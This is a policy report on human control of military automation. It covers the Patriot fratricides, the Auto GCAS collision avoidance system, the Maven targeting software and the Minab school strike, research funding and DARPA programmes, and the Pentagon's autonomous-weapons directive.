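US Central Command blamed the transponder for the Tornado's loss and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this was unjust because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

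The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall but named three shortfalls. The friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units lacked a common picture of the sky. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. The panel called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

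Hawley's laboratory began its own study after the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In October 2004 the team recommended dividing the work differently, so that soldiers made the real firing decisions, and making crews much more expert. The table shows what had happened to these recommendations by 2017, according to Hawley and the Pentagon's test office.

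| Change sought | Who had to act | Position by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Better friend-or-foe identification | Programme office and contractors | A new software build was meant to improve it and to reduce false tracks |
| More human control over firing | Army air defence branch and programme office | The Army had added oversight to the chain of command |
| Practice with confusing situations | Army air defence school | Courses included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer |
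| Much more expert crews | Training command, units and personnel managers | Training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient |

The quickest change was an Air Force order, issued after the second shootdown, that barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order gave people outside the battery control over every shot, but a ballistic missile often arrives before they can give permission. Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of combat, and that it was luck that Iraq fired no more missiles.

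### Why the training did not change

The Army tested new Patriot software, known as PDB-6, that was supposed to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. During the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that some operators also needed more skill to use the software than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley writes that these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

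Hawley attributes this to the rules for acting on test results. When a test finds a fault in equipment, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. When the fault is in training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible, but it believed it had no authority to make them respond. The Army also classified soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from system performance. It was therefore much more likely to act on a finding about human control if someone could express it as an equipment defect.

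Later test reports support Hawley. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* stated that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, that there was no money to fix it, and that management had accepted the resulting risk to the next test. The radar was also unreliable, and there was no money to fix it before the test, but the project office at least planned to replace it. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E again found the training inadequate, as it had been in tests of three earlier software versions.

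The Defense Science Board expected a new system, MEADS, to replace Patriot by about 2015 and give crews a much better picture of the sky, but the Pentagon decided not to field it.

Human factors specialists had also missed these dangers during two decades of work on Patriot. When an Army officer responsible for the system asked how, Hawley reviewed the old assessments and found that the specialists had been preoccupied with controls, symbols and questionnaires. They had not discussed whether a crew could supervise an increasingly automatic weapon. Patriot was also subject to a longstanding requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley observed that developers were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

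*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system to argue that a different organisation might have used similar technology more safely. But the Navy has had failures too. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an investigation traced the crew's mistakes to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Good practice needs funding and attention every year in any service.

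### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people between 1979 and the Air Force's decision to install a remedy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most collision warning systems on fighters only alerted the pilot, which does not help a pilot who is unconscious. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that could also fly the aircraft out of danger.

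Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When it detects a coming collision, it prompts the pilot to act. According to Air Combat Command, if the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

Its designers worked to three rules, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives in order of priority:

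1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or the pilot in danger.
2. Do not interfere. The pilot must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing crashes comes last in the order, which is surprising for a safety device. The designers ranked it below avoiding interference because a system that pulled up during a low-level attack could kill the pilot in another way, and pilots would soon switch it off. They accepted that the system might miss some crashes so that pilots would leave it on.

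In 1998 a team backed by the US and Swedish air forces flew an F-16 through more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights, partly to find out where the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) might interfere with normal missions. In the version FlightGlobal described, the pilot chose the minimum height above the ground. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, said in a statement carried by Defence Blog that the fielded system has an override. The company promotes Auto GCAS as "A Trusted Autonomous System", but data on how often pilots override it or turn it off would be better evidence of trust.

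Auto GCAS also avoids the main difficulty with Patriot. A Patriot operator has to watch a machine for hours and step in at the right moment, which Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggests people do badly. With Auto GCAS, the pilot flies while the software monitors for a collision with the ground, which it can do without fatigue. This task is also narrower than identifying aircraft, which can be disguised or have broken transponders. The design is therefore a poor template for choosing targets, but a good one for other functions with a clear physical limit, such as keeping a weapon inside a set area.

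### Thirty years from prototype to squadron

The Air Force was developing the collision avoidance technology on an experimental F-16 in the mid-1980s. It worked, but operational aircraft could not store enough data to use it, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The storage limit probably explains the early delay better than it explains the sixteen years between the 1998 flights and the first installation. In 2007, the Air Force, the Defense Department and NASA began jointly developing the upgrade that pilots eventually received, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*.

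NLR reports that the prospect of saving money by reducing accidents finally convinced the Pentagon. General Donald Hoffman, who then ran the Air Force's equipment command, publicly made the same case, saying the system would save "a lot more money than it will cost". The argument was easy to check against the accident record, and the Air Force, which would pay for the software, was also the service losing the jets.

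The F-16 programme was also the obvious owner for the system, because it already issued new versions of the aircraft's flight software. In *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014), the programme's manager announced that the next version would include Auto GCAS. Installation began in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two F-16 pilots flew into the ground and died in the last two months of that year, when installation had only just started, but that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

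The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and records its move to the F-35 in 2019. The count is undated, so the total may now be higher. The laboratory developed the system and has an incentive to publicise rescues, but a rescue is easier to verify than most safety claims because the aircraft's flight path shows whether it was about to crash. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 collisions over the fleet's life, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

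### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir, now does much more, and in September 2026 the trade outlet Defense One ran a story headlined "Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app". A few weeks later, Tucker (2026) discussed Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*. The command could learn from the histories of both Patriot and Maven.

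Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average. This average gives an idea of how much checking the reviewers faced, but not of how long each review took, because many teams presumably worked at once and staff may have prepared some targets long before.

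Anthropic, whose Claude model Maven reportedly ran at the time, has been in dispute with the department over contract terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). His public assurance that a person decides therefore cannot establish what that person saw.

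Photographs of the interface exist, including one of a National Guard soldier looking at it in Virginia in February 2026, but they don't settle the points that matter for human control. A tester would want to know whether the screen shows the date of each image, whether it flags conflicting reports about a site, how long reviewers spend on each target and how many they reject. With the logs of a working system, the tester could answer the last two questions in an afternoon.

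### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that it killed at least 123 children. Bloomberg's account draws on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to a summary on the French technology site Developpez.com, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, obsolete images and excessive use of Maven all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, adds staffing cuts to the list, citing the same Bloomberg report.

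Both of those headlines go further than the reported finding, which was that reliance on Maven was one of several contributing causes. That does not establish that the software chose the school, or that the strike would not have happened without it. Even before those headlines, within a month of the strike, a Ukrainian drone developer described it as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

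Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir's denial and the reported finding could both be true. If the military's records wrongly described the building and Maven displayed them accurately, the software would have worked as specified while the staff trusted it too much. Whether that is a product fault depends on what the contract required. The buyer could call a missing date a defect if the contract required the age of each image to stay on the screen (the first measure in the earlier table), but not if it required only speed.

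The Pentagon's findings might show which of these happened. An investigation opened in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays CNN's report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the department had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

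Nine months of silence is not unusual by past standards. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down, according to a 2004 Washington Post article preserved in the AI Incident Database. But Patriot's software changed slowly, whereas Maven could go through many versions in 20 months, and crews would use each one without knowing the findings.

Public evidence therefore cannot show whether research on automation bias shaped Maven's design. The warnings were available, but they did not shape its use enough if the reported findings are right.

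### What the cases share

In all three cases the danger was known well before the outcome, but the cases differed in whether someone with a budget had to act on it. The F-16 programme could put Auto GCAS into a software release it was already preparing. Patriot's programme office could do the same with friend-or-foe identification, but longer training needed money and soldiers' time from commands that nobody could compel. The public does not know who was responsible for making sure Maven's reviewers could catch a bad target.

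Who bears the loss may matter as much to whether a finding is adopted. The Air Force saved its own pilots and jets when it bought Auto GCAS. The Army would have paid for better Patriot training, but the aircraft its crews shot down belonged to the Royal Air Force and the US Navy. No American accident budget includes the loss of the children in Minab. This is an inference from three cases, and the Army clearly did care about the 2003 deaths. Still, it fits the reported reason for buying Auto GCAS better than the idea that good research eventually persuades people on its own.

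The cases also suggest that human control need not be built in from the start. The Air Force added Auto GCAS to an aircraft that had entered service 35 years earlier, and the Army changed Patriot's software and chain of command after 2003, though Patriot's record suggests that equipment is easier to change than the people and habits around it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a campaign group's paper on autonomous weapons, argues instead that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field. Hawley makes a similar complaint about weapons that go over a "waterfall" of development and cannot be redesigned.

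These three cases don't show how often research reaches the field. They are well known because one system killed allies, another saved pilots and the third is at the centre of a scandal. Such a sample would miss successes that nobody wrote about, such as a sensible screen, and findings that were dropped before any accident drew attention to them. Auto GCAS is also not a weapon, so its success is weak evidence of how often research changes the way people select targets.

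It is unclear what to count, since Patriot could be one failure or several recommendations, some of which the Army adopted. A proper estimate would require listing findings, such as every human factors recommendation the services received in a given year, and following each one for a decade or more. The test office's Patriot reports contain something like this on a small scale. By fiscal 2017 the Army had satisfactorily dealt with 15 of the office's 25 earlier recommendations, many of which concerned radar, missiles or test methods. The request to improve operator training was among the ten still open.

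## Who pays for research on human control, and what happens when the funding ends?

The Pentagon's testers kept reporting that Patriot crews needed better training, but there was no money for it. Research on human control also depends on who funds it and for how long. The US government funds a good deal of this research, mostly through projects that last a few years and are paid for from much larger budget lines. It does not publish its total spending on human control.

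### What the Pentagon has requested for autonomy

In its fiscal 2026 request, the department gave autonomy its own budget category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Most of the money was for vehicles, including $9.4 billion for aircraft, while $1.2 billion, or 9%, was for software that makes the machines work together, an official said in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, compare the $13.4 billion with the $1.8 billion the department requested for AI a year earlier. The comparison exaggerates the growth in AI spending because the later figure includes the cost of the drones themselves.

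For fiscal 2027 the department asked for four times as much, $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", in the words of an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026. The department set up the group in 2025 to test drones with the companies that make them. The department also wants $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, according to the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

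Congress is unlikely to provide most of the autonomy money. Only $1 billion of the group's request is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported that none of the spending bills in Congress counted that money. The House Appropriations Committee's version gives the group $1 billion (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*). Hegseth offered no backup plan when a lawmaker asked how he would pay for the group if reconciliation failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*.

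After the November elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Later that month, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee said Congress had run out of time to pass one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The group may therefore get about $1 billion, which would still be more than four times its 2026 budget.

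Pentagon officials used reconciliation because it gives the department longer to spend the money, which suits technology that changes quickly. Senators objected in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress depends on steady yearly funding, and that the department had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. They were thinking mainly of munitions and factories, but their argument for steady funding applies at least as well to research on operators. A one-off payment can buy drones, but a research team needs continuing funding to recruit crews, run trials and repeat them when the software changes.

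### How much of it is for human control?

The Department of War divides the $53.6 billion into five parts. Three parts, totalling $44.8 billion, are for buying unmanned systems, defending against enemy drones and moving supplies. Another $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", which covers software, control layers and interfaces, including ways for a commander to give machines a goal instead of step-by-step orders. The last $4.3 billion is for training, exercises and the staff to run such systems.

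Both of the smaller parts could support human control, but the department gives no separate amount for human factors, assurance (evidence that a system will behave safely) or testing. The interface money could pay for a better abort control or for a screen that lets one person launch more drones.

The closest thing to a measure of funding for research on human control is four lines in the Department of War's research budget that pay for work on people. The amounts are in millions of dollars and exclude one-off funding.

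| Research line | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, Human Effectiveness Applied Research | 130.3 | 145.3 | 103.2 |
| Air Force, Human Effectiveness Advanced Technology Development | 13.5 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Army, Manpower/Personnel/Training Technology | 19.1 | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| Army, Manpower, Personnel and Training Advanced Technology | 14.7 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
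| Total | 177.6 | 195.6 | 148.9 |

The 2027 request would cut these lines by 24% from 2026, or by 16% from 2025. The comparison with 2025 is probably fairer, because Congress often gives science lines more than the department asked for. Together, the lines make up less than 0.1% of the annual research funding in the request.

This is a poor estimate of spending on human control. The four budget lines also fund work unrelated to autonomy, such as personnel selection, and they leave out the Navy, DARPA and any studies inside vehicle programmes. The direction of the change is more informative than the amount.

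Other small budget lines disappear altogether. The Army had $68.2 million in 2026 for three lines named after AI and machine learning, and requested nothing for them in 2027. The Air Force requested nothing for its university research centre on tactical autonomy, which had $6.2 million. The centre, led by Howard University, studies human-machine teaming among other subjects. The services may have moved some of this work to other lines, but a university team would still have to find the office now responsible and persuade it to keep funding the work.

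### DARPA's programmes

DARPA has paid for many of the best-known projects on trust and control. Its programmes end after a few years, and their managers usually leave after three to five years. DARPA does not normally announce a programme's total cost. The yearly amounts appear in its detailed budget justifications, within broad budget lines that also fund unrelated projects.

| Programme | Launched | Aim | Main product |
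|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2017 | Help users understand an AI system and know when to trust it | User studies and a software toolkit |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Keep showing that a machine is safe after it has learned something new | Verification tools and safety monitors |
| Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) | 2018 | Help troops tell fighters from civilians in a city | Prototype software for sensors and robots |
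| In the Moment | 2022 | Find out when people would hand a hard decision to an algorithm | Ways to compare an algorithm's choices with those of experts |
| Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) | 2024 | Measure how well an autonomous system copes with ethically difficult situations | Benchmarks |

XAI's users are the easiest to identify. The programme ended in 2021 and left a public collection of explanation software. The software company Kitware kept developing part of it, a tool that marks which areas of an image a model relied on, and the Pentagon's AI office included that tool in a set for testing AI models. This is a success, but it benefits test engineers, while DARPA had set out to help the person who uses the system on a mission.

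DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme addressed the limits of ordinary testing for machines that keep learning. Engineers can test a conventional flight computer and then freeze its software, but a machine that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. Research teams therefore built monitors that run beside a neural network. A monitor can detect when camera images are unlike the training images and hand control to a simpler, proven program. In one demonstration problem from Boeing, a neural network steered an aircraft along a taxiway. The same kind of monitor could warn the operator of a targeting aid that conditions no longer match those in the trials. DARPA was the first user of the research, continuing some of it in a later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning.

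In its URSA programme, DARPA imagined a sensor near a base that detects someone approaching. A drone flies over and plays a warning, and the system monitors the person's reaction before alerting the soldiers. Lawyers and ethicists worked with the engineers from the start, which is still unusual. But the design has a severe automation-bias problem. A frightened or deaf civilian may not respond to the warning, and the soldiers would then receive an alert that makes an innocent person look hostile.

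DARPA's In the Moment programme uses medical triage after a disaster or a battle, where experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first. Researchers describe the priorities of individual medics, tune algorithms to match them, and show people the resulting decisions without saying whether a person or a machine made them. They then ask which decision-maker people would trust to do the job. The programme was planned to last about three and a half years. Its results would help a commander decide beforehand what to delegate, but not notice when the delegation is going wrong.

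For ASIMOV, DARPA hired seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales, to work out how testers could score a machine on ethically difficult missions. A programme office could put such a score in a contract, which it cannot do with an ethical principle. The danger is that people could use a good score to argue for removing the human operator. A machine that makes sensible choices in a simulated village may still fail to respond to an abort command, so a buyer would need to test both its choices and its response to that command.

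### Why results stall

Most findings about human control have no obvious buyer. The office that buys a radar has a clear reason to pay for improving it, but a rule about when to show an operator the machine's recommendation could improve a dozen systems in four services. Each office can reasonably wait for another to pay for turning that rule into a requirement.

Even an interested office may not be allowed to start a new programme if Congress has not agreed on a budget. In that case Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at the previous year's level. The Pentagon can't begin new programmes under such a resolution without a special exception, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. By CSIS's count, 21 of the last 27 fiscal years began under a continuing resolution or in a shutdown. In fiscal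 2025 the resolution lasted all year. Programmes funded through reconciliation are worse off, because a continuing resolution does not extend them, as the Senate Appropriations Committee pointed out.

If a continuing resolution delays an upgrade to the imaginary image-first screen by six months, the doctoral student who wrote the experimental software may leave before the money arrives. The programme office would then have a published paper but nobody who could run the code.

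A research paper often lacks what a contracting officer wants, which is a threshold, a procedure for checking it and preferably software that a supplier can reuse. Journal editors look for a new effect and a statistical test. Somebody has to turn the research into something the officer can use, but this work does little for an academic's career, because universities promote people mainly for publications and grants. DARPA often asks for working code, but code that runs in a demonstration still needs someone to maintain it.

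Official guidance doesn't necessarily solve this. Lugo and Davis traced an imaginary AI purchase through the planning documents of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found instructions on human oversight in supplementary documents, but not in the core paperwork that programme staff have to complete. Each office has to interpret the instructions for itself. This was a paper exercise, and an experienced office might well look up the extra guidance, though a rushed one probably wouldn't.

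Secrecy rules also push research away from real weapons. A 1985 presidential directive tells agencies to keep the results of unclassified basic science open as far as possible, but the rules are tighter for work closer to a weapon. A standard Pentagon contract clause requires contractors to get approval before releasing unclassified information, unless it comes from fundamental research. US arms export regulations also restrict who may see technical data about weapons, which can exclude a laboratory's foreign students. A university team that wants to publish therefore has a good reason to test people on aircraft silhouettes rather than a real fire-control screen. The programme office can then correctly say that the experiment did not use its system.

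### How often a project finds a user

GAO tried to answer this for DARPA in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015). It began with the 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, but could not produce a reliable success rate, because DARPA defined and tracked transitions inconsistently. So the auditors examined ten programmes closely. They found four things that helped:

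- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- active work with the likely users
- clear technical goals that the project met

Demand and DARPA's lasting interest mattered most. GAO also urged better training for programme managers, and wider release of technical data from finished programmes.

Ten selected cases can't show how much each factor matters in general. The first factor also nearly restates the outcome, since a technology that somebody already wants will find a customer more easily. Still, the list helps explain the difficulty with human control. A research team can meet its technical goals and spend time with soldiers, but it can't create a budget for what it develops. The study is more than ten years old, and in 2025 the department still lacked a settled way to track transitions.

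Research can also move out of the laboratory through small companies. US law requires the larger research agencies to reserve part of their outside research money for these companies through the Small Business Innovation Research scheme. The Air Force's budget line for the scheme held $904.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of War, about five times the four human-research lines combined.

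*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of Air Force award under this scheme: conventional awards, for which officials specify the technology they want, and open awards, for which companies propose whatever they think the Air Force could use. The researchers compared companies that had narrowly won an award with companies that had narrowly lost, which comes close to a random experiment. Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to win later defence contracts outside the scheme. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either, though it led to more small-business awards.

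Rathje, one of the researchers, helped to run the Air Force's open contests, but the method leaves little room for favouritism. The result is awkward for human control because officials who want a better abort function would naturally specify one in a conventional contest, which has the weaker record. In an open contest, they would have to hope that a company sees a market for it. A later contract also doesn't prove that soldiers used the product or that it gave them more control.

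Other Air Force offices that help move inventions from research into use also have uneven budgets. The "Technology Transfer" line would fall from $37.5 million in 2026 to $2.2 million in 2027. The larger "Tech Transition Program" would get slightly more annual funding, $166.1 million, but lose a one-off $296 million.

### Do sponsors shape the questions?

A sponsor can influence a field by choosing which proposals to invite, without censoring anyone. In the Moment funds research on what makes people willing to delegate, and ASIMOV funds research on whether a machine is fit for a difficult mission. Both questions are worthwhile, and both rest on the assumption that more delegation is coming. A researcher who suspected that no crew could properly check a thousand targets a day would have trouble fitting that question into either programme.

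Sponsors can also end a line of research. In March 2025 the Pentagon scrapped its social science portfolio, cancelling 91 studies to save a little over $30 million in the first year. The cuts included the Minerva Research Initiative, which had paid university researchers to study security questions since 2008. The department named climate change and migration among the subjects it no longer wanted to fund. Research on how soldiers, officials and the public respond to AI is also social science, so it lost a likely source of money too.

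There is less evidence that sponsors dictate researchers' findings. DARPA's own XAI review reported that explanations sometimes made people perform worse. Hawley worked for the Army while documenting its failures with Patriot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for limits on military AI, although both authors work at a US national laboratory and note that the views are their own. It also cites a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that urges universities to protect scientific independence as military interest in AI grows. All of this criticism became public, so these cases do not show how many studies sponsors declined to fund or researchers decided not to propose.

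Some independent funding exists for related research. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy announced $20 million for research on safe learning-enabled systems, and Britain's civilian research funder put £33 million into a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. These schemes were not designed around weapons, though some of the results should apply to them. An outside team can study automation bias with volunteers and a laptop, but it can't easily recruit an air-defence crew, and it can't see how often Maven's users reject a recommendation.

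The best argument for military sponsorship is that it gives researchers access to military personnel and systems. Research on Navy personnel supervising simulated missiles, research on West Point cadets and the Army's study of Patriot all required military cooperation. The exercise in which one person supervised 100 robots was part of a DARPA programme on swarms, and Auto GCAS came from an Air Force laboratory. Without the armed forces, the field would rely on studies of students and online volunteers and would know very little about crews.

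On this evidence, sponsors seem to influence researchers' choice of subject more than their findings. More civilian grants would give researchers more choice of subject, but not access to crews and systems. The department could provide some of this access at little cost by giving independent researchers, under security clearance if necessary, the logs of how operators respond to the systems it already uses.

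## What does US policy require of an autonomous weapon's design?

A rule that obliged every programme to use a research finding could get it into weapons even if no office wanted to buy it. The Pentagon's closest equivalent is its policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The latest version known to be public is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), although a rewrite was due in September 2026. The directive covers design, development, purchase, testing and use. It binds the department but not its suppliers, so it affects companies only through what programme offices ask for.

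### Which weapons count as autonomous

A company might design a small drone that dives onto tanks. If the operator marks one tank on a screen and the drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous. It remains so even if software finds the tank, tracks it, ranks it above others and times the strike, as long as the operator decides to attack that tank. If the operator instead draws a box on a map and sends the drone to destroy any tank inside it, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Adding a video link and a working abort button would make it "operator-supervised", which is still a category of autonomous weapon.

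The drone also counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, or one model of tank, is not a specific target group. If it were, an operator could "select" every tank of a given model in a country, and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the department intends to use it, so identical hardware can be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. That would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use, though a change of procedure might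 make it autonomous.

Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. Human control over such a missile depends on good intelligence and on the crew following these procedures, since nothing in the missile's design enforces it.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion seems to cover targeting software such as Maven, at least while the software only makes recommendations and people decide.

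### What the design has to do

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the term flexible because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack needs a different level of human judgment from a drone searching a town. But a test engineer can't fail a design for allowing too little judgment unless someone has written down how much that weapon needs.

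The other requirements are more concrete, but they also leave the numbers to someone else.

| What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The weapon completes its attack within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions | How long and how large |
| If it cannot, it ends the attack or gets more input from an operator | Which of the two, and how fast |
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface, which shows the system's status | How operators prove that they understand it |
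| Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Whether these work after launch |
| The relevant staff can audit the technology and its data | What the system records |
| Testing covers realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts | The pass mark |
| Engineers check after every later change that safety features still work | How much testing each change needs |

The rule on time and area is the most important one for a weapon that loses its radio link. Suppose a commander gives the tank-hunting drone ten minutes and a square four kilometres wide. When the time runs out, the drone must stop or ask for instructions, and if the enemy is jamming the radio, it can only stop. This limits the harm a disconnected weapon can do, but until the time runs out the directive allows the drone to keep searching and attacking without contact.

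An operator's ability to call off an attack is part of the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, but other autonomous weapons do not need it. They must still follow the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify whether a person or the software does this, or how quickly. A more specific requirement, such as breaking off within two seconds of an abort command, would have to come from the programme office.

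The directive reflects one of the lessons of Patriot, where the Army had treated the crews' performance as separate from the system's. It counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of system failure, and requires the head of each service to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but does not specify those levels.

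The directive does less to address automation bias. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the research on aircraft recognition described earlier, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, but the interface rules don't require anyone to count how many wrong recommendations operators catch. A screen could be clear, show the system's status and have an obvious off switch, and operators could still approve most of the system's mistakes. Realistic testing might reveal this if the testers looked for it.

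The directive tells the Pentagon's research chief and its AI office to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. The research chief also oversees how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. If those officials do this well, a programme office could copy their numbers into a specification; otherwise each office has to come up with its own.

### The directive does not demand a human in the loop

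In June 2026 a Pentagon official told a reporter that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official also cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

The 2023 text contains no such rule and instead sets out how officials may approve weapons that pick their own targets. US policy does not prohibit these weapons, the Congressional Research Service notes, contrary to a number of news reports. "Human judgment" means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who understands the tank-hunting drone, limits it to a set area and ten minutes, and orders the launch may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the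 tank before the drone hits it.

The official may have been describing what US forces do now. That would be somewhat reassuring, but commanders can change a practice without amending the directive.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

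Reviewers check seven points before development and seven before fielding. The points in the first review include whether the design has the features people need to exercise judgment, whether it limits attacks in time and area, how it accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether there are plans for testing. By the second review, trials must have shown that the interface, training and doctrine together allow appropriate human judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

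An approval no longer covers a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. If the supplier of the tank-hunting drone retrains its image-recognition software every month, someone has to decide each month whether the change is substantial, a term the directive does not define.

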